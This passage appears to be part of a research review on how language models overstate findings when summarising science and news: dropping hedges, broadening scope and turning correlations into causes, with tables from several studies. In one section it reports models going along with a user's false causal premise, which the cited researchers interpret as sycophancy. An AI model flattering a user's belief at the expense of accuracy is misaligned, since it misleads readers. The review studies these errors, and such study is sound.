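| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
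| Llama 3.3, 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Models dropped hedges most often when rewriting papers as news. Where a paper said that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors could make a wound regenerate, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4-nano, which had the lowest rate of dropped hedges, kept "provide evidence that". Models also dropped hedges in plain paraphrases. One paper suggested that parents' happiness "may be strongest" when they first have a child, and Gemini wrote that it "is strongest".

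Most of the shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The lower range is probably more useful for deciding how much to worry about a summary, since readers disagree about slight shifts.

The gap between science and radiology is harder to interpret. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have seen general scientific claims in training and reuse familiar phrasings, which they cannot do with an observation about one patient. But the prompt for paraphrasing science also told the models to avoid copying phrases from the text, while the prompt for single X-ray sentences did not. A model that avoids copying "our results suggest" has to use another expression, which may be stronger or weaker.

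The bias towards certainty has exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on X-ray reports. A ceiling effect could distort such comparisons, because a text that is already certain can hardly become more so. To check for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings sound more certain and 20% to 50% of the most certain ones sound less certain. Claude and Gemini even strengthened about a fifth of the most certain findings, for instance by changing "show" to "demonstrate".

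Larger models were not consistently better. For news rewriting, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Distorted | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
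| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Among Claude models, distortion fell with size, almost entirely because the larger models raised certainty less often. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so the "general bias" towards certainty that Belem and colleagues report does not extend to OpenAI's larger models on this task. The judge is from the same family as GPT-5.4, which might have affected the result, but one of the older classifiers also found that GPT-5.4-mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it (16.4% against 10.8%). All these experiments ran between March and May 2026 and do not cover later models.

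Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output, for up to five paraphrases in all. Nearly all the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the X-ray reports kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) changed first to "may be present" and then to "are present". The X-ray sentences gave the models more hedges to remove. They contained three times as many per word as the scientific findings, partly because the researchers had picked half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertainty. News is often rewritten repeatedly in a similar way, from a press release to an agency report to a summary, though Belem and colleagues did not test such a chain.

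An experiment with longer texts comes closest to summarisation. The five models from the first table paraphrased 500 research abstracts and summarised each in a single sentence. The judge compared certainty only for claims that appeared in both the source and the output, so claims that a summary left out did not count. Across both tasks, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty. That is well below the rates for single sentences, but the changes were far more one-sided. GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty 3.1 times as often as it lowered it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 11.3 times as often. Nobody has checked the judge against human readers on this task, and Belem and colleagues call the result initial evidence.

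### Models and journalists

Belem and colleagues used their judge to measure a distortion rate of 23.9% in sentences journalists had written about the SPICED findings. The five models' rates for news rewriting were 44% to 75%, about two to three times as high, but Belem and colleagues point out that the comparison is not controlled. The journalists wrote whole articles, with their own aims and with information beyond one sentence from a paper, while each model had a single finding and a one-line instruction.

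The selection of texts also favoured the journalists. Belem and colleagues used only findings whose news version had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the paper's content, so the comparison left out the less faithful news sentences but kept the models' worst rewrites.

Another measure gives a very different figure for people. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, also used pairs from SPICED, but had annotators with a degree in the field rate the certainty of each text separately on a four-point scale. The ratings differed in 60% of the pairs, which included tweets as well as news. Certainty rose in 33% of the news pairs. The 60% is probably too high, because two noisy ratings will often differ even when the texts are equally certain, and these annotators agreed only slightly better than chance. It is also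 not comparable with the models' 44% to 75%, which comes from a different method.

Whether journalists tend to overstate findings is still unsettled. Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with their descriptions in the news and found that the news versions were, on average, less certain. However, they used a trained model to estimate certainty, and Belem and colleagues later found that related classifiers from the same project missed increases in certainty.

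### Claims that become too broad

A summary can keep every "may" and "suggests" and still claim too much if it drops the limits on whom or what a finding applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

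They classed the conclusions of a text as generalised if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people in the study
- a recommendation to act, such as that doctors should offer a treatment

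Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). A summary over-generalised if it contained a generalised conclusion and its source did not. For instance, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, and the present tense makes a result about the participants sound like a general fact about coffee.

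On the 100 medical abstracts, with a plain request for a summary, these shares of texts had generalised conclusions:

| Text | Share with generalised conclusions |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% |
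| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 89% |

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the last six models, the newer ones, in March 2025. They conclude that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA and Claude fit that pattern, and Claude's share doubled between versions 2 and 3.7, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

They also recommend the Claude models on the grounds that these did not differ significantly from the originals. That is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share was twice that of the abstracts and almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that over-generalise. The p-values, 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but neither meets the stricter 0.025 that the paper set for this analysis.

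Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise research for other doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalisations, but this figure compares odds, not percentages. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, five times the odds would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the percentage.

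This is a better comparison than the one with journalists, because people and models summarised the same articles. But experts writing for experts may be more careful than most science writers. The models were also limited to versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, leaving out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

The coding measures something different from certainty distortion, so the two can give different results. Summary (a) has lost its hedge but would be coded as restricted, because it is in the past tense and contains no recommendation. "People who drink a lot of coffee may be less prone to gout" keeps a hedge but would be coded as generalised, because it is a present-tense statement about a whole category. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims in their data often had hedges such as "suggests" or "may".

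A change of tense alone is also a weak sign of error, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that present-tense claims can be justified. In their more worrying cases, the summary omits several limits at once. In one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

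### Possible causes

A model might drop hedges to save words, but it can also make a text sound more certain without shortening it, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows". Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain, but news rewriting still raised certainty after they accounted for length. For several models, about 45% to 55% of the news rewrites within one word of the source's length sounded more certain.

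Compression can also remove signs of certainty. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, compared transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with summaries by Qwen2, a small 2024 model. The summaries had fewer conversational hedges, such as "kind of" and "I wonder", and words of certainty also became rarer. Spoken monologues are full of both, so summaries of news articles may not show the same pattern.

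Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards more certainty, with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable word, rather than random sampling, in which it picks words partly by chance. This suggests that chance selection of stronger words is not the cause of dropped hedges. Greedy decoding would increase distortion if the stronger word were often slightly more probable, because sampling would still pick the weaker word some of the time and greedy decoding never would.

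Peters and Chin-Yee's results point the other way. At temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee tested different models and measured tense and scope instead of certainty, so both results could be right. Together, the results give no reason to expect one temperature setting to protect both hedges and limits of scope.

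Models' own beliefs do not appear to be the main reason they drop hedges, even though their stored knowledge can override a name in an article. If belief were the main cause, a model that already thinks coffee prevents gout would be more likely to drop the "may" from that claim. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how confidently, and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which the researchers regard as no meaningful relationship. This result is informative only insofar as a model's answers to such questions reveal what influences its writing.

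Models may instead have learned the style of each kind of text in pretraining. Science journalists tend to open confidently, whereas radiologists have set phrases for degrees of doubt. This fits the news results, where Claude Haiku 4.5's distortion rate rose by 27 percentage points when it wrote as a journalist instead of paraphrasing. It does not explain why 37.5% to 64% of the plain scientific paraphrases changed the level of certainty, even though hedging is normal in scientific prose.

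The remaining possible cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering, which found that models began to favour strong wording after this kind of training and that raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee favour a similar explanation. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, generalised less than most of the other new models, but a single model is weak evidence. Neither team ran a direct test, which would give a model the same rewriting task before and after preference training.

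Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation for why summaries lose limits of scope. In *Generics in science communication*, they asked scientists, laypeople and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, how widely they took generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to apply. Laypeople interpreted them more broadly than most scientists did, and the models more broadly still. Peters and colleagues suggest that models over-generalise because they interpret the generics in a source more broadly than its authors intended. That could explain how a broad claim becomes broader, but it explains less well why a model would turn a restricted claim into a generic, which was the most common change in the 4,900 summaries. A model that interprets generics broadly should, if anything, be less likely to use one for a narrow result.

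### Which losses change the claim

One objection to all these counts is that a summary has to leave things out, and three sentences can't hold every qualification from a 700-word article. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists dropping important qualifications among the problems that make it hard to decide whether a summary sentence is faithful.

Entailment helps to separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. If a summary leaves out a detail that only adds information, the claim becomes weaker and the source still supports it. For example, "less likely to develop gout" is a weaker claim than "12% less likely to develop gout". If the summary leaves out a restriction, such as a hedge, a condition or a limit of scope, the claim becomes stronger and the source may not support it.

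A summary should keep or drop some details together. The 12% applies only to people who drink "three or more cups a day", so a summary that includes the percentage should also include the number of cups. "Heavy coffee drinkers may be less prone to gout" omits both, and is shorter and more faithful than summary (a). It is shorter because it leaves out the figures, and the hedge "may" adds only one word.

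A summary does not need to keep every hedge. One of the X-ray reports had the sentence "This could potentially be projectional", meaning that a shadow might be an effect of the angle of the image. Either "could" or "potentially" would have been enough. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* allows for this by asking whether a missing hedge overstates the conclusion.

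Entailment does not settle whether a summary can leave out a caution that is in a separate sentence from the finding. In the coffee item, Dr Lee's remark that diet may explain the association comes after the finding. An extractive summary that copies only the first sentence is faithful by any definition, but it omits diet. That seems acceptable if the summary reports a tentative association, but much more serious if it implies that coffee protects people, because the omitted remark was the source's reason for not making that claim.

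### Ordinary news articles

The study closest to everyday news, and one of the oldest, is Kolagar and Zarcone's *Aligning Uncertainty* (2024). It used 150 texts of 600 to 700 words from *Education Week*, an American news site about schools, and from a self-help blog. GPT-4 summarised each text in at most 200 words, then marked the expressions of uncertainty in both the original and the summary and sorted them into five types. A program matched each summary passage containing a marked expression to the most similar passage in the original, and the researchers checked whether the original passage had an expression of the same type.

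| Type | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (possibility) | "It may be raining" | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Dynamic (necessity and the like) | "I have to go" | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Doxastic (belief) | "He believes that…" | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Investigation | "We examined…" | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Condition | "If it rains…" | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| All | | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Precision is the share of the summary's expressions that had a match in the article. Overall precision was 0.67, so a third had no match, either because GPT-4 had added uncertainty or changed its type, or because the program had found the wrong passage. Recall is the same number of matches divided by the number of expressions in the matched passages. It can be low even when the summary contains no error. If an article has two "may"s in one passage and the summary covers both with a single "may", recall is only 0.5, so the recall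 of 0.49 does not mean that half the hedges were lost. Conditions had the lowest precision, but there were only 35 of them in the summaries.

GPT-4 marked 1,425 expressions in the articles and 632 in the summaries. Given the average lengths, that is about 1.5 per 100 words in the articles and 2.7 in the summaries, so the summaries may even have been more hedged than the articles. But not all of these expressions are hedges ("I have to go" is not), and the marking was unreliable. Linguists found that 59% of GPT-4's first annotations were correct. After GPT-4 revised its work using their corrections, its accuracy was about 80% on two articles they had not corrected before. The study therefore gives no usable rate of lost hedges, but it is a reason not to assume that news summaries are always less hedged than their sources.

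The other studies in this section used material even less typical of news. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, "news" means one scientific sentence rewritten in a newspaper's style, and Peters and Chin-Yee's sources are journal abstracts and articles. Much of the uncertainty in ordinary news is different: police "believe" that a fire was deliberate, a minister "could" resign, a company "allegedly" hid its losses. None of these studies reports how often a current model drops such words when it summarises a whole news article.

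## How summaries turn a correlation into a cause

Summary (b) of the coffee item is "Drinking coffee cuts the risk of gout by 12%, a study suggests". It keeps the source's hedge but replaces a correlational claim with a causal one.

The two claims lead to different predictions. If coffee cuts the risk of gout, people who start drinking it will lower their risk. If coffee drinkers merely develop gout less often, starting might change nothing. A correlation can arise in several ways. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with wine and disease. In the coffee item, coffee may protect people from gout, early gout may put people off coffee, or coffee drinkers may differ in some other way that affects their risk, such as diet, which Dr Lee mentions.

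### The claim strength scale

Researchers measure this error by placing claims on the claim strength scale. The table shows typical wording for each step, with examples from press releases. Most of the table comes from *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

| Step | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No relationship stated | – | "Many rheumatoid arthritis patients not getting recommended drugs" |
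| 1. Correlational | "at high risk of", "associated with", "predictor" | "Suicide risk greater for people living at higher elevations" |
| 2. Conditionally causal | "may", "might", "appear to" or "probably" with a causal verb | Being overweight in middle age "may increase the risk of certain dementias" |
| 3. Causal | "increase", "reduce", "lead to", "contribute to" | "Traffic noise increases the risk of having a stroke" |

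A summary exaggerates if its claim is higher on the scale than the same claim in the source. This means ℓ(*y*) > ℓ(*x*), where ℓ(*x*) is the step of the source's claim and ℓ(*y*) is the step of the summary's. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) defines exaggeration detection in terms of this difference.

The finding in the coffee item is at step 1. Summary (b) is at step 3, or step 2 if "suggests" counts as a sign of doubt, so it exaggerates the finding either way.

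A summary can make a stronger claim than its source while sounding less certain. "Coffee may prevent gout" sounds less certain than "coffee drinkers were less likely to develop gout", but it is one step higher in claim strength because it suggests that coffee might have an effect. A measure of certainty distortion could therefore miss the exaggeration, or even rate the summary as more cautious than the source.

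The scale also applies to each claim separately. The coffee item contains a causal claim, since the National Coffee Board called coffee protective. A summary that reports this as the Board's opinion is at step 3 and is faithful. Summary (b) is unfaithful because it attributes a causal claim to the study.

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) traces a real finding from step 1 to step 3. In the original paper, a higher intake of magnesium "is associated with" a lower risk of stroke and other conditions. In a Reuters story, foods rich in magnesium "may have health benefits". A tweet reduced this to "#Magnesium saves lives".

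Researchers divide the steps differently. Sumner and colleagues used seven, including one for "linked to", which they considered ambiguous, and another for "can". Li, Zhang and Yu (2017), in *An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News*, merged these into four. They put "can" with "may", reasoning that science journalists do not seem to distinguish between the two, whereas Yu and colleagues count "can" as fully causal. "Coffee can prevent gout" is therefore at step 2 for Li, Zhang and Yu but step 3 for Yu and colleagues. Li, Zhang and Yu also put explicit denials of a relationship on the bottom step, while Yu and colleagues classify them as correlational or causal, depending on the wording.

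### Press officers and journalists

People turned correlations into causes long before language models did, and studies of press releases provide a baseline. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. For research that had found only correlations, they compared the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story with the paper's abstract and discussion. The main claim was stronger than the paper's in 33% of the press releases and 39% of the news stories.

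Much of the exaggeration in the news may have come from the press releases. When a press release was exaggerated, 81% of the news stories about it were too, compared with 18% when it was not. This is a correlation, as Sumner and colleagues say, and some findings may be easier for both press officers and journalists to overstate. Exaggeration did not clearly attract more coverage, since 57% of the exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

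These results matter for news summaries because the news article may already overstate the research. A faithful summary will then repeat the overstatement, and readers can detect it only by checking the original paper.

Yu and colleagues used a classifier instead of manual coding, so they could cover far more press releases. They found 16,431 press releases from 2008 to 2020 about observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. For 6,244 of these, the conclusions of the paper's abstract contained correlational claims and no causal ones. Of those 6,244 press releases, 1,391 (22%) still made a fully causal claim. Universities did this more often than journals (25.3% against 16.7%), and the overall rate fell slightly after 2010.

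The 22% is lower than Sumner and colleagues' 33% partly because Yu and colleagues counted only changes from a correlational claim to a fully causal one. Sumner and colleagues counted any strengthening of the claim, including a change from "associated with" to "might increase". When members of Sumner's team later merged the correlational, ambiguous and conditional steps, their figure fell from 33% to 19%. Much of the measured exaggeration therefore depends on whether "may prevent" counts as a serious overstatement of "associated with".

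### Headlines by language models

In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models make the same mistake. They took 100 abstracts from Spurious Correlations, a website that collects statistically significant but meaningless relationships, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. They told each model to act as a journalist at a major US outlet and write a "catchy and engaging headline". Three researchers then rated each headline on the four-step scale.

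Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, extended the test to 1,000 abstracts. They also tried a second role, in which the model was a senior researcher announcing the finding on a university website. The table gives the share of causal headlines, counting both conditional and direct claims:

| Model | As journalist | As researcher |
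|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

One headline at the top of the scale was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power". A conditional headline suggested that the British Virgin Islands may be using more fossil fuel because of Taylor Swift's popularity.

Carro and colleagues compare Claude's 17.5% with the 22% that Yu and colleagues found in press releases. The 22% leaves out conditional claims, which the models' rates include. Leaving them out for the models too could only lower the models' rates. But the press releases were about health research, where a causal link is usually plausible, and their writers weren't told to be catchy. The figures therefore don't show whether models or press officers exaggerate more.

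Some of the causal headlines may have been faithful, because some abstracts contained causal wording, and this wording seems to have influenced Claude's headlines. In the role of a journalist, Claude wrote correlational headlines for 84.1% of the abstracts without causal wording and 71.7% of those with it. Carro and colleagues were testing whether models invent causes where none exist, so they counted every causal headline as an error. In a test of faithfulness, a causal headline would be correct if the abstract made a causal claim, even an absurd one.

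In the test with 100 abstracts, all three models wrote causal headlines more often when Carro and colleagues changed the prompt so that the journalist using the model wrongly described the finding as a "fascinating and unexpected causal relationship". The rise was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at "17%" from a starting rate of 35%. That could mean a rise to 52%, if the 17% is in percentage points, or to about 41% if it is relative. Claude's rate with the false premise was still lower than the other two models' rates without it.

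Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with a user's beliefs. The models may also have treated the user's remark as information about the study, which is reasonable when a prompt contains only an abstract. Under either explanation, a request to summarise "this article on how coffee prevents gout" could produce a causal summary of a correlational article.

These results are a weak guide to news summaries because the correlations were absurd and at least some of the abstracts were written as jokes. The stated aim of one is to explore a "shockingly electrifying relationship" between Will Smith films and power generation in Kosovo. A model might write a joke headline in response, and few readers would believe it. A causal headline about coffee and gout would be believable, which could make a model either more or less likely to write it.

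Asking the models for a catchy headline also made them more likely to use strong verbs, though a headline can be short without a causal verb. "Coffee drinkers get less gout" is only one word longer than "Coffee cuts gout risk".

All three models are also old, dating from 2024, and newer studies of summaries have mostly measured related errors. For instance, Peters and Chin-Yee tested models in 2025 for overly broad claims, which are not necessarily causal. The headline rates are a good reason to check summaries for invented causes, but they are not an estimate of how often a model from late 2026 would invent one.

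### Events joined by "after", "amid" or "because"

Coffee consumption and gout are quantities that researchers measure in many people. Most news is about single events, and a summary can invent a cause there by joining two events that the article reports side by side. Suppose an article reports that a company cut 200 jobs on Monday and that its chief executive resigned on Tuesday, without connecting the two. A summary could combine them in several ways:

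- "The company cut 200 jobs and its chief executive resigned" states no connection.
- "The chief executive resigned after the company cut 200 jobs" states the order of events.
- "The chief executive resigned amid job cuts" makes the cuts the background to the resignation.
- "The chief executive resigned because of job cuts" states a cause.

The last version is plainly unfaithful. The version with "after" is harder to judge. It is literally true if the article is, so it passes a strict entailment test. But writers usually mention an earlier event because it is relevant, so a reader may conclude that the cuts led to the resignation. "Amid" is even vaguer. Like "linked to", both words can suggest a cause without stating one.

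Short summaries encourage such joins because they leave less room to give each event its own sentence. Models may also be prone to the post hoc fallacy of assuming that an earlier event caused a later one. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Joshi and colleagues found this fallacy in models they had trained on synthetic texts about events.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), lists invented causes among the errors AI assistants make. This category covers causal connections that the evidence does not support and misleading accounts of cause and effect. The examples come from public broadcasters' evaluations of answers to questions about the news, not of summaries of single articles.

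The German broadcaster ZDF asked Microsoft's Copilot whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Copilot implied that the public reaction to the alleged salute had led to Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump. According to the toolkit, the public record contains no evidence of such a link. This is the same kind of error as in the invented story about the chief executive, because both events were real topics in the news and only the connection was unsupported.

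The other example gives the wrong cause for a real effect. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT replied that his "tariff escalation caused a stock market crash in April 2025". Radio-Canada's evaluator objected that the turmoil came from the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, not from the escalation between the United States and its North American partners. If the rest of an answer is about Canada and Mexico, a reader will probably connect the crash with them, although "tariff escalation" could loosely include the April tariffs.

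The claim strength scale would not detect this error. "The North American dispute caused the crash" and "the reciprocal tariffs caused the crash" are both at step 3, although they give different causes.

### Detecting exaggeration automatically

In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) built a classifier that compares the sentence stating the main finding in a paper's abstract with the sentence stating the same finding in a press release. It classifies the press release as understating, matching or exaggerating the finding.

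They tried two approaches. In the direct approach, the model learns from pairs of sentences labelled with the right answer. In the second, the model learns to place single sentences on the claim strength scale, and a program then compares the results for the two sentences in a pair. For the coffee item, the second approach would put the source's finding at step 1 and summary (b) at step 3, and so report an exaggeration.

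Labelled pairs of press releases and abstracts were scarce. Wright and Augenstein assembled 663 from the work of Sumner and colleagues and from a follow-up study. The press release matched the abstract in 406 pairs, exaggerated it in 144 and understated it in 113. They used 100 pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.

To learn more from so few examples, they turned the task into filling in a blank. They gave RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to predict missing words, a text of the form "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters claims are …" and trained it to supply the last word. Words such as "mistaken" and "wrong" stood for exaggeration, and "preliminary" for understatement. For single sentences, "proven" stood for a causal claim, "cautious" for a conditional one and "estimated" for a correlational one. They then used several models trained this way to label a much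 larger set of texts, and trained a final classifier on those labels.

The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the three possible answers. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's answers of one kind that are right) with recall (the share of cases of that kind that it finds). The last column is for Wright and Augenstein's own method, which added examples from the other approach to the training data.

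| Approach and main training data | Ordinary training | Filling in blanks | With both kinds of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, 100 pairs | 29 | 39 | 47 |
| Claim strength, 200 sentences | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Claim strength, 4,500 sentences | 59 | 60 | 61 |

A program that labelled every pair "matches" would be right for about 61% of them but have an F1 score of only about 25, because it would never find an exaggeration or an understatement. The best classifier did far better, though not well enough to rely on for individual sentences. Placing sentences on the scale worked better than comparing them directly, but this test favoured that method because the right answers came from human ratings of claim strength and the classifier only had to get the direction of the change right. If it put a correlational abstract at step 0 and a causal press release at step 2, both steps would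 be wrong but the verdict would be correct.

The classifiers did best on pairs in which both claims were correlational and on exaggerations of a correlational abstract, so summary (b) is one of the easier cases. They did worst when one claim was conditionally causal and the other fully causal, or when both were fully causal. A summary that drops the hedge from "coffee may prevent gout" to give "coffee prevents gout" would therefore be a hard case.

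Some of this difficulty may come from inconsistent labels. In Wright and Augenstein's test pairs, "can" is labelled as conditionally causal. Their training data included press release sentences from Yu and colleagues, who label it as fully causal. A classifier that learned Yu and colleagues' rule would get some test pairs wrong for that reason alone.

Sentence structure causes other mistakes. Yu and colleagues' classifier gave a causal label to a sentence about children "at increased risk for sleep breathing disorders that can impair" their development. The main claim is correlational, and the causal verb appears in a side remark. The classifier also made mistakes on background statements such as "choking is a leading cause of injury among children", which contain causal language but do not report the study's finding.

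People find some of these sentences difficult too. Li, Zhang and Yu gave two graduate students about 50 correlational and causal statements that their program had misclassified, and the students' F1 scores were only 44 and 63. By contrast, two annotators who labelled a random sample of 200 sentences for Yu and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95. People who know the rules can evidently place most claims on the scale easily, but a minority are hard even for careful readers.

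A program that used such a classifier to check news summaries would also have to find the right source sentence to compare with the summary. Wright and Augenstein gave the classifier two sentences already known to be about the same finding, but a news article can contain several claims about the same subject. If the program compared summary (b) with the National Coffee Board's statement that coffee was protective, it would find two causal claims and report a match.

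### Knowledge or the writing task

A model might write "coffee cuts the risk" because it can't tell a correlation from a cause, or because it can but fails to do so when writing a headline or advice. Only the first problem would require a model that understands causes better.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested newer models on this question, using business advice rather than summaries. He wrote six scenarios in Japanese about companies that had adopted generative AI, each with a correlation that did not prove a cause. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after the company adopted AI, but it had improved its workflow at the same time. In an academic prompt, he asked the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In a practical prompt, he presented the same data and asked for advice to use at a management meeting.

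An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as the improved workflow, or went further and described what evidence would be needed. In a second experiment, Okumura asked for practical advice again and followed each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Each percentage in the table is based on 60 answers:

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | After the reminder |
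|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Whether an answer was cautious depended heavily on the exact question. Of the 35 cautious answers to the six practical prompts, 34 came from the one that asked "How should we judge this?" The other five prompts asked how to carry out or present a decision, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious.

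Okumura concludes that the models can express caution about causes but that requests for practical help suppress it. The results support this, although both the academic prompt and the reminder mentioned causal relationships, which may have cued the models to consider them. The experiment shows that the models can explain why a correlation is not proof of a cause when someone raises the subject. It is weaker evidence that they would notice the problem in an academic task without that cue.

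An answer that did not count as cautious also did not necessarily contain a false causal claim. Okumura gave vague reservations such as "please consider carefully" one point out of three, and an answer needed at least two to count as cautious. The Claude models averaged about one point on the practical prompts, so many of their answers probably had such a reservation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. When Okumura scored 50 of its practical answers himself, he agreed with its scores on 90% of them.

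Tests of older models suggest that the errors come partly from how models judge causes, not only from how they write. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave the three models from the headline study lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing who had taken a drug and who had recovered. The researchers designed the lists so that the drug made no difference. The models then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "quite effective". The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never gave the correct answer of 0, and Gemini gave it 20.5% of the time.

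These models found effects that did not exist even when they had no headline to make catchy. Carro and colleagues warn that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would inflate the scores. The researchers also had no human participants for comparison. Gemini was the best of the three at judging the drugs, but Claude wrote the fewest causal headlines, so skill at judging evidence may be a poor guide to how carefully a model words a claim.

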